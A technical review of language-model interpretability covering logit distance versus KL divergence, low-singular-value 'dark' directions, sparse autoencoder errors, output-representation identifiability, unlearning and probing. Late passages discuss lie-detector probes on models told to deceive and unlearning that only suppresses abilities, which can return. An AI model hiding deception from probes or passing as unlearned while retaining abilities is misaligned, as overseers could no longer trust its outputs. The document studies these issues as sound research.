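The move to (2, 0) raises the logits of A and B by 2 and lowers C's by 4. This changes the log-odds of A against C by 6, but C's initial probability was only 0.001. The move to (1, 1) changes the log-odds of A against B by just 1, but these two tokens share almost all the probability. It therefore produces a KL divergence about 19 times larger, even though its squared logit distance is 48 times smaller. The variance rule estimates the KL divergence accurately for the move to (1, 1) but overstates it by more than a factor of three for the move to (2, 0), because a change of 6 in log-odds is too large for the approximation.

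Logit distance does provide an upper limit. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, implies that the exact KL divergence is at most one eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest logit change. That squared gap is at most 2D, so

KL(p ‖ p′) ≤ D/4

For the move to (1, 1), the limit is 0.125 and the true value is 0.120. A tiny logit distance therefore guarantees a tiny KL divergence. But when two changes both move the logits appreciably, the one with the larger logit distance may change the prediction less.

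### The effective null space and the dark space

The singular value decomposition of the unembedding splits the space of normalised states into perpendicular singular directions, ranked by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. Each direction's singular value is the length of the logit change that a step of length 1 along it produces. In the toy model, these directions are the x and y axes, with singular values of 4.90 and 0.71. At (1, 0), the direction with the smaller singular value has the larger effect on the output.

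Earlier research had mostly treated the least amplified directions as nearly irrelevant to the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values in GPT-2 Small drop close to zero at around the 755th of 768. They called the space of the last few directions an "effective null space". Some neurons in the model's final feed-forward network write almost exclusively into this space with large weights, which was surprising because training penalises large weights and these neurons seemed to have little effect on the logits.

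Stolfo and colleagues attribute the effect of these "entropy neurons" to the final normalisation. Writing into the effective null space makes the hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks the part that determines the logits. Suppose a state is (3, 0) and the unembedding ignores the second coordinate. Adding 4 to that coordinate increases the length from 3 to 5, so RMSNorm shrinks the first coordinate to 60% of its previous value. Log-odds of 3 between two tokens then fall to 1.8. If these are the only tokens, the leading one stays ahead, but its probability falls from 95% to 86%.

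To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation scale recomputed and once with it held constant. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was constant. Entropy neurons also appeared in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B.

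Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied a larger set, the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA 2 models, and called these directions "dark" by analogy with dark matter. He found that they are important for handling surplus attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention even when no earlier token is useful, and models learn to direct the surplus to the first token, which serves as an "attention sink". In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feed-forward network writes a large vector at that position, almost entirely in the dark directions, and the last few layers erase it.

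Removing the dark component after early or middle layers raised the loss sharply. When Cancedda instead swapped these components between texts, the attention sink stayed intact, because the first token's state is the same in every text, and the loss no longer rose sharply. Keeping the dark space and removing the next 25% of directions after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

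The dark space has other uses at later positions. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, left the first token alone and shuffled the dark components of the other tokens across four middle layers. In one test, the model had to follow a passage that contradicted a well-known fact. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases before the shuffle and 22% after it. As a control, they shuffled enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to raise loss on ordinary text by the same amount, which left the figure at 81%. When the model had to answer questions about cities from memory alone, the dark shuffle had almost no effect, whereas the control lowered accuracy from 100% to 83%. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%. These are effects on later computation, so they don't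 measure what the same directions do at the output step.

Another result suggests that much of the unembedding can be removed with little effect on the output. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) deleted coordinates from the unembedding vectors of GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J. They fitted a regression that predicts a token's average log-probability from its unembedding vector, and ranked the coordinates by the size of their slopes. When they deleted the lowest-ranked coordinates first, they could remove 30% to 40% before a measure of similarity between generated texts fell below 0.80 out of 1. When they deleted the highest-ranked first, quality deteriorated immediately.

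This ranking favours coordinates that make tokens common or rare in general, which are not necessarily the ones that separate two plausible tokens in a particular sentence. Cho and colleagues also averaged probabilities over many texts before computing KL divergence, so opposite changes in different texts could cancel out. Their experiment therefore shows that the deletion preserves the models' overall statistics, but not that it preserves each prediction.

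### A test on the smallest singular directions

Xu directly tested whether the least amplified directions have little effect on predictions. The study covers ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The models each read 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens, and Xu examined the prediction after the last token. Xu used 512 of the documents only to compute an average normalised state.

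Xu folded the normalisation's gains into the unembedding, removed shifts that softmax ignores, and then divided the singular directions into twenty equal bands. In each of the other 1,024 documents, he replaced the state's component in the bottom band with the average component, which deleted whatever was specific to that document. For comparison, he did the same in eight random subspaces of the same dimension, rescaling each change to the length of the bottom-band change. He held the normalisation scale constant, so the experiment measured only the direct effect on the logits.

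As expected, the bottom-band changes moved the logits less, with squared logit distances 9% to 29% of those for random changes. But the KL divergence they caused was several times larger in every model, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models. Xu also found that the loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next, rose more. The most likely token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% after the random changes.

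Random directions may be too easy a comparison, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Xu also tested a subspace of the same size along the directions in which states vary most. Changes there produced 2.0 to 7.6 times the KL divergence of random changes, so a large effect on the prediction is not unique to the bottom band. But these changes usually moved the logits more too. Per unit of squared logit distance, they produced 0.4 to 2.5 times the KL divergence of random changes, compared with 12 to 38 times for changes in the bottom band.

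Removing the top band of singular directions raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band in nine of the ten models, so the smallest singular directions are not the most important in total. But the bottom band matters far more than expected from its logit distance. Over most of the spectrum, the effect per unit of logit distance stayed within about a factor of two of random.

The pair formulas explain how this can happen. A direction has a small singular value when unembedding vectors across the whole vocabulary differ little along it, but the few plausible tokens in a given context may still differ along it. Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens and measured the share of its squared length in the bottom band. This share was several times the 5% expected for a random direction. Much of the excess came from a general property of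 frequent tokens, since pairs drawn according to average probability also had a high share. The share for the two most likely tokens was still 1.29 to 1.59 times the share for those pairs.

Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, Xu raised the softmax temperature, the constant that divides all logits, to make the probabilities more equal. At a temperature of 8, the bottom-band changes had only 9% to 30% of the KL divergence of random changes, close to the ratio of their logit distances. In the second, Xu replaced a document's bottom-band component with that of a donor document whose most likely token was the first document's second most likely. This moved the log-odds between the first document's two most likely tokens towards the donor's. In nine models, it closed a median of 15% to 54% of the gap beyond what random replacements closed. The result for Qwen3-8B was too uncertain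 to establish an effect.

The effect was uneven across documents. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom band had a larger effect than random changes in 83% to 93% of documents, but its total KL divergence was larger in only 47% to 68%. In the median document, the extra loss compared with random changes was close to zero. The tenth of documents with the most extra loss accounted for 63% to 115% of the total (above 100%, the remaining documents together had less loss than under random changes). Extra loss appeared mainly where more than 5% of the difference between the two leading tokens lay in the band. An average over many texts can therefore hide that a change barely affects most predictions but strongly affects a few.

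Compression gives a practical test, because a common way to shrink a matrix is to discard its smallest singular directions. When Xu discarded 20% of the unembedding's directions this way, the loss rose by 0.11 to 1.24 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than when he discarded random directions. When he instead ranked the same singular directions by their expected effect on KL divergence, the loss rose by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than with random deletion. A third method, which chose a subspace to minimise the logit error on real hidden states, did even better in most models. Logit distance is thus still useful for compression when it takes into account how hidden states vary, which ranking by singular value alone does not.

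The main comparison held at earlier token positions, on computer code and in two instruction-tuned models, in all but one of 56 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code. The study covers only the final hidden state, short texts, and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the compressed models were not retrained. The modified states may also be unlike any that the models produce naturally.

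### Reconciling the two findings

An effective null space can exist even though the smallest singular directions matter disproportionately, partly because the studies use "smallest" for different ranges. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues analysed the last 12 of 768 directions, whose singular values are almost zero. The limit KL ≤ D/4 guarantees that a modest change there has hardly any direct effect on the output. Xu studied the bottom 5% of directions, whose average squared singular value is 31% to 41% of the average over all directions, so the logit changes are small but far from negligible. Only the Qwen models had near-zero directions in this band, three in the smaller model and two in the larger. When Xu excluded them, the KL divergence rose to 7.7 and 8.5 times that of random changes, because these directions had taken up much of the length of the change without affecting the prediction.

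The two studies also measured different routes to the output. Entropy neurons act by changing the normalisation scale, which Xu held constant. Both routes can operate in the same model, and changing the bottom band still had a larger effect than random changes when Xu let the scale adjust. Stolfo and colleagues also changed the output of individual neurons, while Xu replaced everything a state held in the band, including information that helps decide between the leading tokens. One neuron's small direct effect on the logits does not show that the rest of the band has little effect.

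A near-zero singular value is good evidence that changing the final hidden state along the corresponding direction has little direct effect on the output probabilities. However, if the model recomputes the normalisation scale, a large enough change can still make the prediction more or less confident. A singular value that is small but not near zero is much weaker evidence, because the effect depends on which tokens are plausible in that context.

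### Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

The same problem arises in practice with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each vector corresponds to an understandable feature. Training usually minimises the squared distance between the original state and its reconstruction, with a penalty or limit on the number of active features. Researchers then often replace the original state with the reconstruction and check whether the model's predictions stay similar. They usually do this at a middle layer, so the remaining layers also affect the result.

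Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared autoencoder reconstructions in GPT-2 Small with random points at the same distance from the original states. On average over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. This suggested that the autoencoders systematically lost information the model needs.

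*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that much of this gap came from the random changes used for comparison. Gurnee's random points spread the error equally over all directions, including many in which real states hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between artificial states with the same pattern of variation as real ones. These changes generally caused about as much KL divergence as the reconstructions, though the match varied by layer. Autoencoder errors therefore no longer looked unusually harmful, but the two kinds of random change still show that errors of equal length can affect the output quite differently.

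In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders directly on a model's output. They inserted each autoencoder's reconstruction into the frozen model and minimised the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the resulting increase in loss was less than 45% of the increase caused by standard autoencoders with the same number of active features. In one comparison at nearly equal loss, the autoencoder trained on the output used an average of 27.5 features per token, compared with 69.4 for the standard one.

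End-to-end training of autoencoders produced hidden states much further from the originals at every later layer than standard training. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried adding a penalty on the distance at later layers, which kept most of the improvement in predictions and brought the later states about as close to the originals as standard training did. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving a hidden state in the direction of an end-to-end autoencoder's error caused little KL divergence up to a distance of about 50, but the divergence rose steeply beyond that. Two real states at the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average. A small effect on the output at one distance therefore does not guarantee a small effect further along the same direction.

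End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because each step runs the language model. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) used ordinary reconstruction training for most of the run and added KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss that the reconstructions caused, and for most sparsity levels it matched or exceeded full end-to-end training. Karvonen kept the reconstruction term because training on KL alone gave worse results.

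*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model's weights and keeps the autoencoder fixed. Karvonen found that combining such adjustments with his method added little, which suggests that the two methods correct mostly the same error. A rank-2 adjustment to the autoencoder achieved more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning, so much of the output error may come from very few directions. However, better predictions did not consistently make the features more useful, since scores on a set of interpretability tests improved on some tasks and fell on others.

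More recent research often controls for the choice of training target. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares a method trained on output KL with transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward network using sparse features and normally minimise squared error. Since part of the new method's advantage could come from its training target, the paper also trains the transcoders on output KL. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) aims to preserve what newly fitted linear classifiers can read from the states, a target between reconstruction and output. Its guarantee does not extend to the original model's later layers, which keep their old weights and may be unable to use the reconstruction.

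Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, decomposed hidden states from seven models into components. Using the same dictionary of components, they learned one set of weights to reconstruct the states and another to preserve the model's output probabilities. Each component's weight was between 0 and 1, with a penalty on the total weight. In the median model, reconstructing the states took 73% of the total possible weight, while preserving the output probabilities took only 6.6%.

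The states rebuilt with the second set were very inaccurate, with a squared error 96% as large as if every state had been replaced with the average state, compared with 21.5% for the first set. Yet the model's accuracy at predicting the next token or a masked one fell by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the first set. The KL divergence was 2.0% of the model's original loss, compared with 0.9%. The more accurate reconstructions preserved the output better, but the difference was small considering how much more of each state they kept.

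## Whether similar outputs require similar representations

Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs. They may find that a model has stopped explaining how to make a weapon, or that its probabilities match those of a trusted model. These findings support conclusions about the model's hidden states only if constraints on outputs also constrain representations, which is the converse of transfer.

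### Two states or two models

If two hidden states in the same model give identical next-token distributions, their normalised states are also identical, as we saw earlier, because both pass through the same unembedding. But states that are far apart can still give nearly identical distributions. In the toy model, the states (5, 0) and (10, 0) are 5 apart, but both give A and B probabilities of about one half, and the KL divergence between the two outputs is below 10⁻¹¹.

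Two models have separate unembeddings, and the third coordinate of one model's hidden state, for example, has no particular relation to the third coordinate of the other's. The distance between their states on the same prompt therefore means little. A better test is whether a single matrix turns the first model's state into the second's for every prompt.

### Models with identical distributions

Take a model with normalised states z and unembedding W, and choose any invertible matrix A. A second model with states Az and unembedding WA⁻¹ has exactly the same logits, because

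(WA⁻¹)(Az) = Wz

For example, let the matrix A turn each state (x, y) of the toy model into (x + y, y). The unembedding vectors of tokens A, B and C become (2, −1.5), (2, −2.5) and (−4, 4). The state (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), and its logits are still 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

The linear identifiability theorem says that, under a condition called diversity, two models with the same distributions on all prompts can differ only in this way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof adapted from earlier papers. Diversity requires that the differences between one model's unembedding vectors span all d dimensions, and that the differences between its states do too. The two models must share a vocabulary and a hidden size, but their earlier layers can have entirely different designs.

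The proof uses the same matrix of unembedding differences as Nazir and colleagues' method for recovering a state from log-odds. Call it L for one model and L′ for the other, with the same tokens in both. Diversity lets us choose tokens that make L invertible. Since the two models agree on all log-odds, every prompt x satisfies

Lz(x) = L′z′(x), and therefore z(x) = L⁻¹L′z′(x)

The matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same for every prompt. It is invertible because the states z(x) span all d dimensions, and a matrix of rank less than d could not produce them.

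If a linear probe can read a property from one model's final states, another probe can therefore read it equally well from the other's. The second probe needs different weights because the coordinates have changed. Distances between states can also change. In the example above, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart before the transformation and 1 apart after it.

In real transformers, normalisation restricts which linear maps can relate the hidden states of two models with identical output distributions. If we move RMSNorm's gains into the unembedding, all normalised states have the same length, and a linear map that preserves the length of enough varied states must be a rotation or a reflection. Two RMSNorm models with identical distributions would then normally have the same distances between these states.

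Without diversity, part of the state can be unconstrained. Suppose every state in the toy model had a third coordinate, and every unembedding vector had a zero there. Two models could have identical distributions even if the third coordinate encoded the language of the prompt in one model and was always zero in the other. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that identical distributions imply a linear relation only between the components of the states that contribute to the logits, even when the models have different hidden sizes. The remaining components can differ in any way. GPT-2 Small comes close to this case, since its last 12 singular directions hardly affect the logits directly.

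Marconato and colleagues also ask which linear properties all models with the same output distribution must share. For example, suppose a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question may be a linear function of the state after the text alone. If this property involves only components that contribute to the logits, then either every model with that distribution has it or none does. However, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model but not in another with the same outputs, unless we ignore the components that never affect the logits.

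### Models with nearly identical distributions

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same distributions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the theorem does not extend to models that are only close in KL divergence. However small the KL divergence, two models can be that close without their final states being linear transformations of each other.

A small version of the construction uses four tokens, "east", "north", "west" and "south". In the first model, their unembedding vectors have length ρ and point in the four compass directions. The second model swaps the vectors of "west" and "south". In both models, the state for each prompt has length 1 and points in the direction of the most likely token's vector. Prompts whose most likely token is "east" or "north" therefore have the same states in both models, while the states for "west" and "south" are swapped. No linear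 map takes the first model's states to the second's, because the states for "east" and "north" span the plane, so a linear map that keeps both fixed also keeps every other vector in the plane fixed.

On a prompt that favours "west", both models give "west" the same probability. They disagree about the unlikely tokens, because "east" is opposite "west" in the first model and "north" is opposite it in the second. As ρ grows, this disagreement grows too, but its effect on KL divergence disappears:

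| ρ | Probability of "west" | KL divergence | Difference in the log-odds of "north" against "east" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 24 |

The hidden states are the same in every row. As we saw in the previous section, KL divergence changes very little when the log-odds between two very unlikely tokens change.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models of this kind. Raising the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the two models' states never rose above 0.001. This measure is 1 when one set of states is an invertible linear function of the other and near 0 when the two have almost no linear relation.

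The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training produces them. The construction also requires near-certain predictions on every prompt, whereas in text several next words are often plausible. When two tokens are both plausible and the KL divergence is tiny, the log-odds between them must be nearly the same in both models.

The evidence from trained networks is weaker than the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and limited the final states to two coordinates so that they could plot them. In one model, the cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships, while in a retrained copy it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation of their states was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their output distributions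 was about 1.13, far from zero. The experiment therefore shows that models with similar test loss can arrange their states differently, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical distributions do so.

### Output distances that constrain representations

Two models must have similar representations if their outputs are close enough under a stricter measure. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and across labels, after rescaling them by the typical spread of the log-odds. It gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the two models' representations, which normally runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the hidden size. For a hidden size of 768, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart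 for the bound to be useful.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, derive a guarantee from a simpler quantity. It is the squared logit distance D from the previous section, measured between two models instead of two states and averaged over inputs. When this average is small enough, the mean canonical correlation between the two models' representations must be close to 1. The guarantee is weaker if the logits vary little in some direction.

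They also prove that KL divergence limits the logit distance when every token's probability is at least some floor τ in both models:

D ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so τ cannot exceed 1/50,257, and the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 24 million. Even with the largest possible τ, a KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that D is below about 24,000. A realistic τ would be smaller, making the bound even looser.

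This matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, usually by minimising KL divergence. In experiments on synthetic data and images, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained on logit distance had final states more linearly similar to the teacher's than students trained on KL did. On images labelled with attributes, linear probes also recovered the teacher's attributes much better from the students trained on logit distance. The experiments did not include language models.

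All these results concern the vector that enters the unembedding. Representations in earlier layers can vary more without changing the output, because later layers can compensate. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with two linear layers and find that two networks can compute the same function with dissimilar hidden representations, or different functions with similar ones. Representations can vary much less among networks whose function survives random noise in their weights. Training may therefore produce more similar representations than the output alone requires. In the 2025 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks also learned closer distributions and more similar representations.

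### A KL penalty during training

Developers who fine-tune a model often penalize the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, hoping to limit side effects. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives an example of what such a penalty can miss. Anyone who obtains a model's hidden states may be able to reconstruct the prompt, so Bell tried to train GPT-2 Small to make different prompts harder to tell apart from their hidden states. The training objectives were designed to reduce the distances between these states along directions with little influence on the predictions, or to change these distances relative to those along more influential directions. Bell added a KL penalty with weight 0.1 to keep the outputs close to the original model's.

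Bell tried four objectives at several strengths, each for 10,000 steps with one random seed. Training mostly shrank all distances together. In the run with the greatest shrinkage, distances fell by 55% to 56% along both the influential and the less influential directions, while perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose only from 1,330 to 1,344. An attacker can undo this by rescaling the states. That run's objective also penalized moving away from the original hidden states, but the penalty's weight was at most 10⁻⁵, too small to have much effect.

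Bell attributes the failures to the symmetry described above, in which the states are multiplied by a matrix and the unembedding by its inverse. A KL penalty cannot detect this change because the outputs stay the same. Uniform shrinking is one example, and it can leave the unembedding as it is. A transformer that normalises the inputs to every layer can shrink everything it adds to the residual stream by the same factor and still compute the same outputs.

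The explanation fits another of Bell's runs less well. In that run, an objective that rewarded larger distances along the influential directions increased those distances about sixfold. Bell interprets this as stretching part of the state while the unembedding compensates. But stretching only some directions generally changes the length that normalisation divides by, so the unembedding cannot cancel the stretch exactly. Perplexity also rose to 4,716, compared with 1,330 without the new objectives, so the outputs had clearly changed. Even 1,330 is very high for GPT-2 Small, so these results may not carry over to a model that predicts text well.

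Any training that compares only outputs, including output-level consistency training, allows a model to produce similar outputs from different representations. Whether the model does so depends on what else the loss rewards and on random variation during training.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly outputs and representations change when fine-tuning removes a behaviour. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the models had to represent. In the main experiment, a symbol at the top expanded into two symbols, each of these expanded into two more, and so on for four levels, producing a text of 16 tokens. Every symbol had six possible expansions, which served as synonyms.

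After a million training steps, researchers deleted half of the expansion rules for every symbol and continued training the model only on texts that used the remaining rules. The loss did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules, but their share in the model's own texts soon fell from about one half to nearly zero.

To test the representations, they replaced a permitted expansion in a text with a deleted synonym and compared the two normalised states from which the model predicted the last token. The two states remained almost identical to each other long after the model had stopped producing the deleted rules. The model could also still use deleted rules in a prompt to predict a permitted continuation. Both the similarity and this ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

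The two processes responded differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. The time until suppression was proportional to 1/η, while the time until the representations deteriorated was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues explain that a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps if successive updates push it the same way, but only about η√t if their signs vary at random. Dividing the learning rate by ten would therefore make suppression take ten times as long and the deterioration of representations a hundred times as long.

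In another test, they removed a token from the loss once its logit was 8 below the largest, so that training no longer pushed already suppressed tokens further down. Use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. This supports the view that accumulated noise, rather than continued pressure against the behaviour, destroys them. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values could preserve the representations throughout the run without preventing suppression. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made the representations deteriorate sooner.

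Late in training, the model's representations deteriorate, but it still generates almost no deleted rules and still predicts permitted texts well. Its outputs do change noticeably when a prompt contains deleted rules. The identifiability theorem requires agreement on all prompts, which a test set of only permitted texts doesn't check.

A more realistic experiment used a model with 34 million parameters, trained on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. Luo and colleagues then trained it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. Only after about step 100 did its hidden states for coherent French sentences become more similar to those for the same words in shuffled order, which suggests that it was losing the ability to represent French. The results were similar with Turkish in place of French. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5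 billion parameters, where the fine-tuning changed formatting habits in code, this delay between the change in outputs and the change in representations appeared only in some cases.

### Claims that a model has unlearned something

"Unlearning" usually means training a model to lose some knowledge or ability while keeping the rest. If the model stops producing the unwanted text, this shows suppression on the tested prompts. In the grammar experiments, the model suppressed the behaviour long before it lost the representations behind it. Luo and colleagues suggest that many models described as having unlearned something are in this intermediate state, which would explain why other prompts or further training can bring the ability back.

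Suppression can still be fairly robust. When Luo and colleagues gave the grammar model the first half of a text containing deleted rules, it almost always completed the text with permitted ones. Prompting with the forbidden patterns therefore did not bring them back, but retraining on the full grammar did. When retraining began after suppression but before the representations had deteriorated, the model relearned the upper three levels of rules much faster than an untrained model learned them. When it began after they had deteriorated, the model kept this advantage only at the top level. These results come from one random seed. Relearning had already begun to slow while a linear probe could still read the representations almost perfectly, so a successful probe does not fully show how easily a behaviour will return.

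A large change in the hidden states is not good evidence of removal either, because rotating or rescaling them can leave all their information intact. A probe trained before unlearning may fail afterwards only because the coordinates have changed, so researchers need to fit a new one.

A demanding test of unlearning compares the model with one trained from the start without the unwanted data. If the two had identical output distributions on every prompt, including prompts about the removed topic, the theorem would guarantee that linear probes could recover the same properties from their final states. A small average KL divergence on a test set does not guarantee this, and neither result shows what earlier layers still contain.

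## What a probe can read and what the output expresses

Probes often find information in hidden states that a model's answers do not reflect. In one small model described below, a linear probe can distinguish conclusions that follow from their premises from those that do not, but the model answers that all of them follow. The conclusion that the model knows but does not say combines several claims, and good evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

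### Presence, use and expression

A hidden state contains information about a property if a probe can predict the property from that state on new examples. Later layers use the information if changing it would change what they compute. The output expresses the information if a specified aspect of the output, such as a log-odds or the text, varies with the property.

Whether a property counts as present in a hidden state depends on the kind of probe. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different states, so a probe of unlimited complexity could in principle recover anything about the prompt. A successful linear probe shows, more specifically, that the property is easy to read from the state.

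A representation can contain information that the output step does not use. In the earlier example, a probe could identify the prompt's language perfectly from the third coordinate, but that coordinate does not affect the output probabilities.

The output step can also use information that the text never expresses. Suppose token A is "yes", token B is "no", x stays at 1, and y is 2.5 for valid conclusions and 1.5 for invalid ones. The probability of "yes" is then 0.92 for valid conclusions and 0.82 for invalid ones. The log-odds separate the two groups perfectly, but software that picks the most likely token always writes "yes".

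A probe's accuracy can mislead. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe learns to predict a random label assigned to each word. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels, so a useful probe should do much better on the real property than on the control task. In a 2022 review, Belinkov stressed that a model may not use the information a probe can decode.

Another old objection is that a probe may read a correlated feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses lie detectors trained on models that researchers had told either to be honest or to deceive. If the two instructions are equally common, a probe that reads only the instruction agrees with whether the model lied at a rate of

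½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of lies under that instruction. If the model lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 98% when told to deceive, this probe looks 98% accurate at detecting lies. Probes could still tell the instructions apart when the responses contained no claim that could be a lie.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens turns the state hₖ after layer k into a provisional token distribution by applying the model's own output step early:

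softmax(W norm(hₖ))

*J-Space* explains this as the distribution the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. It is the model's real output after the last layer but only hypothetical at earlier layers, because the layers that follow do add something.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. Among prompts where the model had strongly favoured the word before the ban but obeyed it, the word's lens probability peaked about two layers before the end and then fell to an average of 0.22. Someone who read the lens at the peak would have overestimated how likely the model was to break the rule.

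The logit lens also assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gives implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may be represented differently at different layers. The tuned lens therefore learns a matrix Aₖ and an offset bₖ for each layer. Leaving out the normalisation, its distribution is

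softmax(W(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

The tuned lens is a kind of probe trained to forecast the model's output, by minimising the KL divergence between the distribution it produces from a layer and the model's final one. If a layer holds only an intermediate fact from which later layers compute the answer, the lens may already show the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the learned transformation can hide intermediate steps in this way.

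A lens can also miss information that affects the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. When the task was naming a country's capital, adding a function vector to a Llama base model gave 88.0% accuracy, but the logit lens and the tuned lens each scored 5.6%.

### How much reaches the logits

Because the full next-token distribution determines the normalised state, a linear probe on all the logits can read anything that a linear probe on the normalised state can, at least in exact arithmetic. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much a small number of logits reveals.

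They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple geometric objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere, to be answered in one word. They then trained probes to predict features of the picture, either from hidden states or from the logits of the first answer token. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the object was in the picture:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy on the object's colour | Accuracy on its size | Average error in counting the other objects |
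|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Top 500–600 logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The log-odds of "yes" against "no" contain little besides the answer, but the logits of other tokens reveal a lot about the picture. Some of this information only repeats the question, which often names the colour, but probes could also read features of the object that the question did not mention. When Fedzechkina and colleagues imitated a commercial service that reveals only the 20 largest logits for each query, the best accuracy on colour fell to 0.48, still well above chance.

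### Grammaticality and string probability

A probe and an output quantity can also disagree because they measure different things. A language model's probability for a sentence depends on its grammar, its meaning and how common its words are, so a sentence with a common error can be more probable than a correct but strange one. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether hidden states separate grammaticality from meaning and word frequency.

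One study took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. It trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token, then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had collected or constructed, whose errors are much subtler. In six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe judged grammaticality better than the sentence's average log-probability per token did. On pairs of grammatical sentences where one was implausible, the average log-probability did better. The two scores correlated only weakly.

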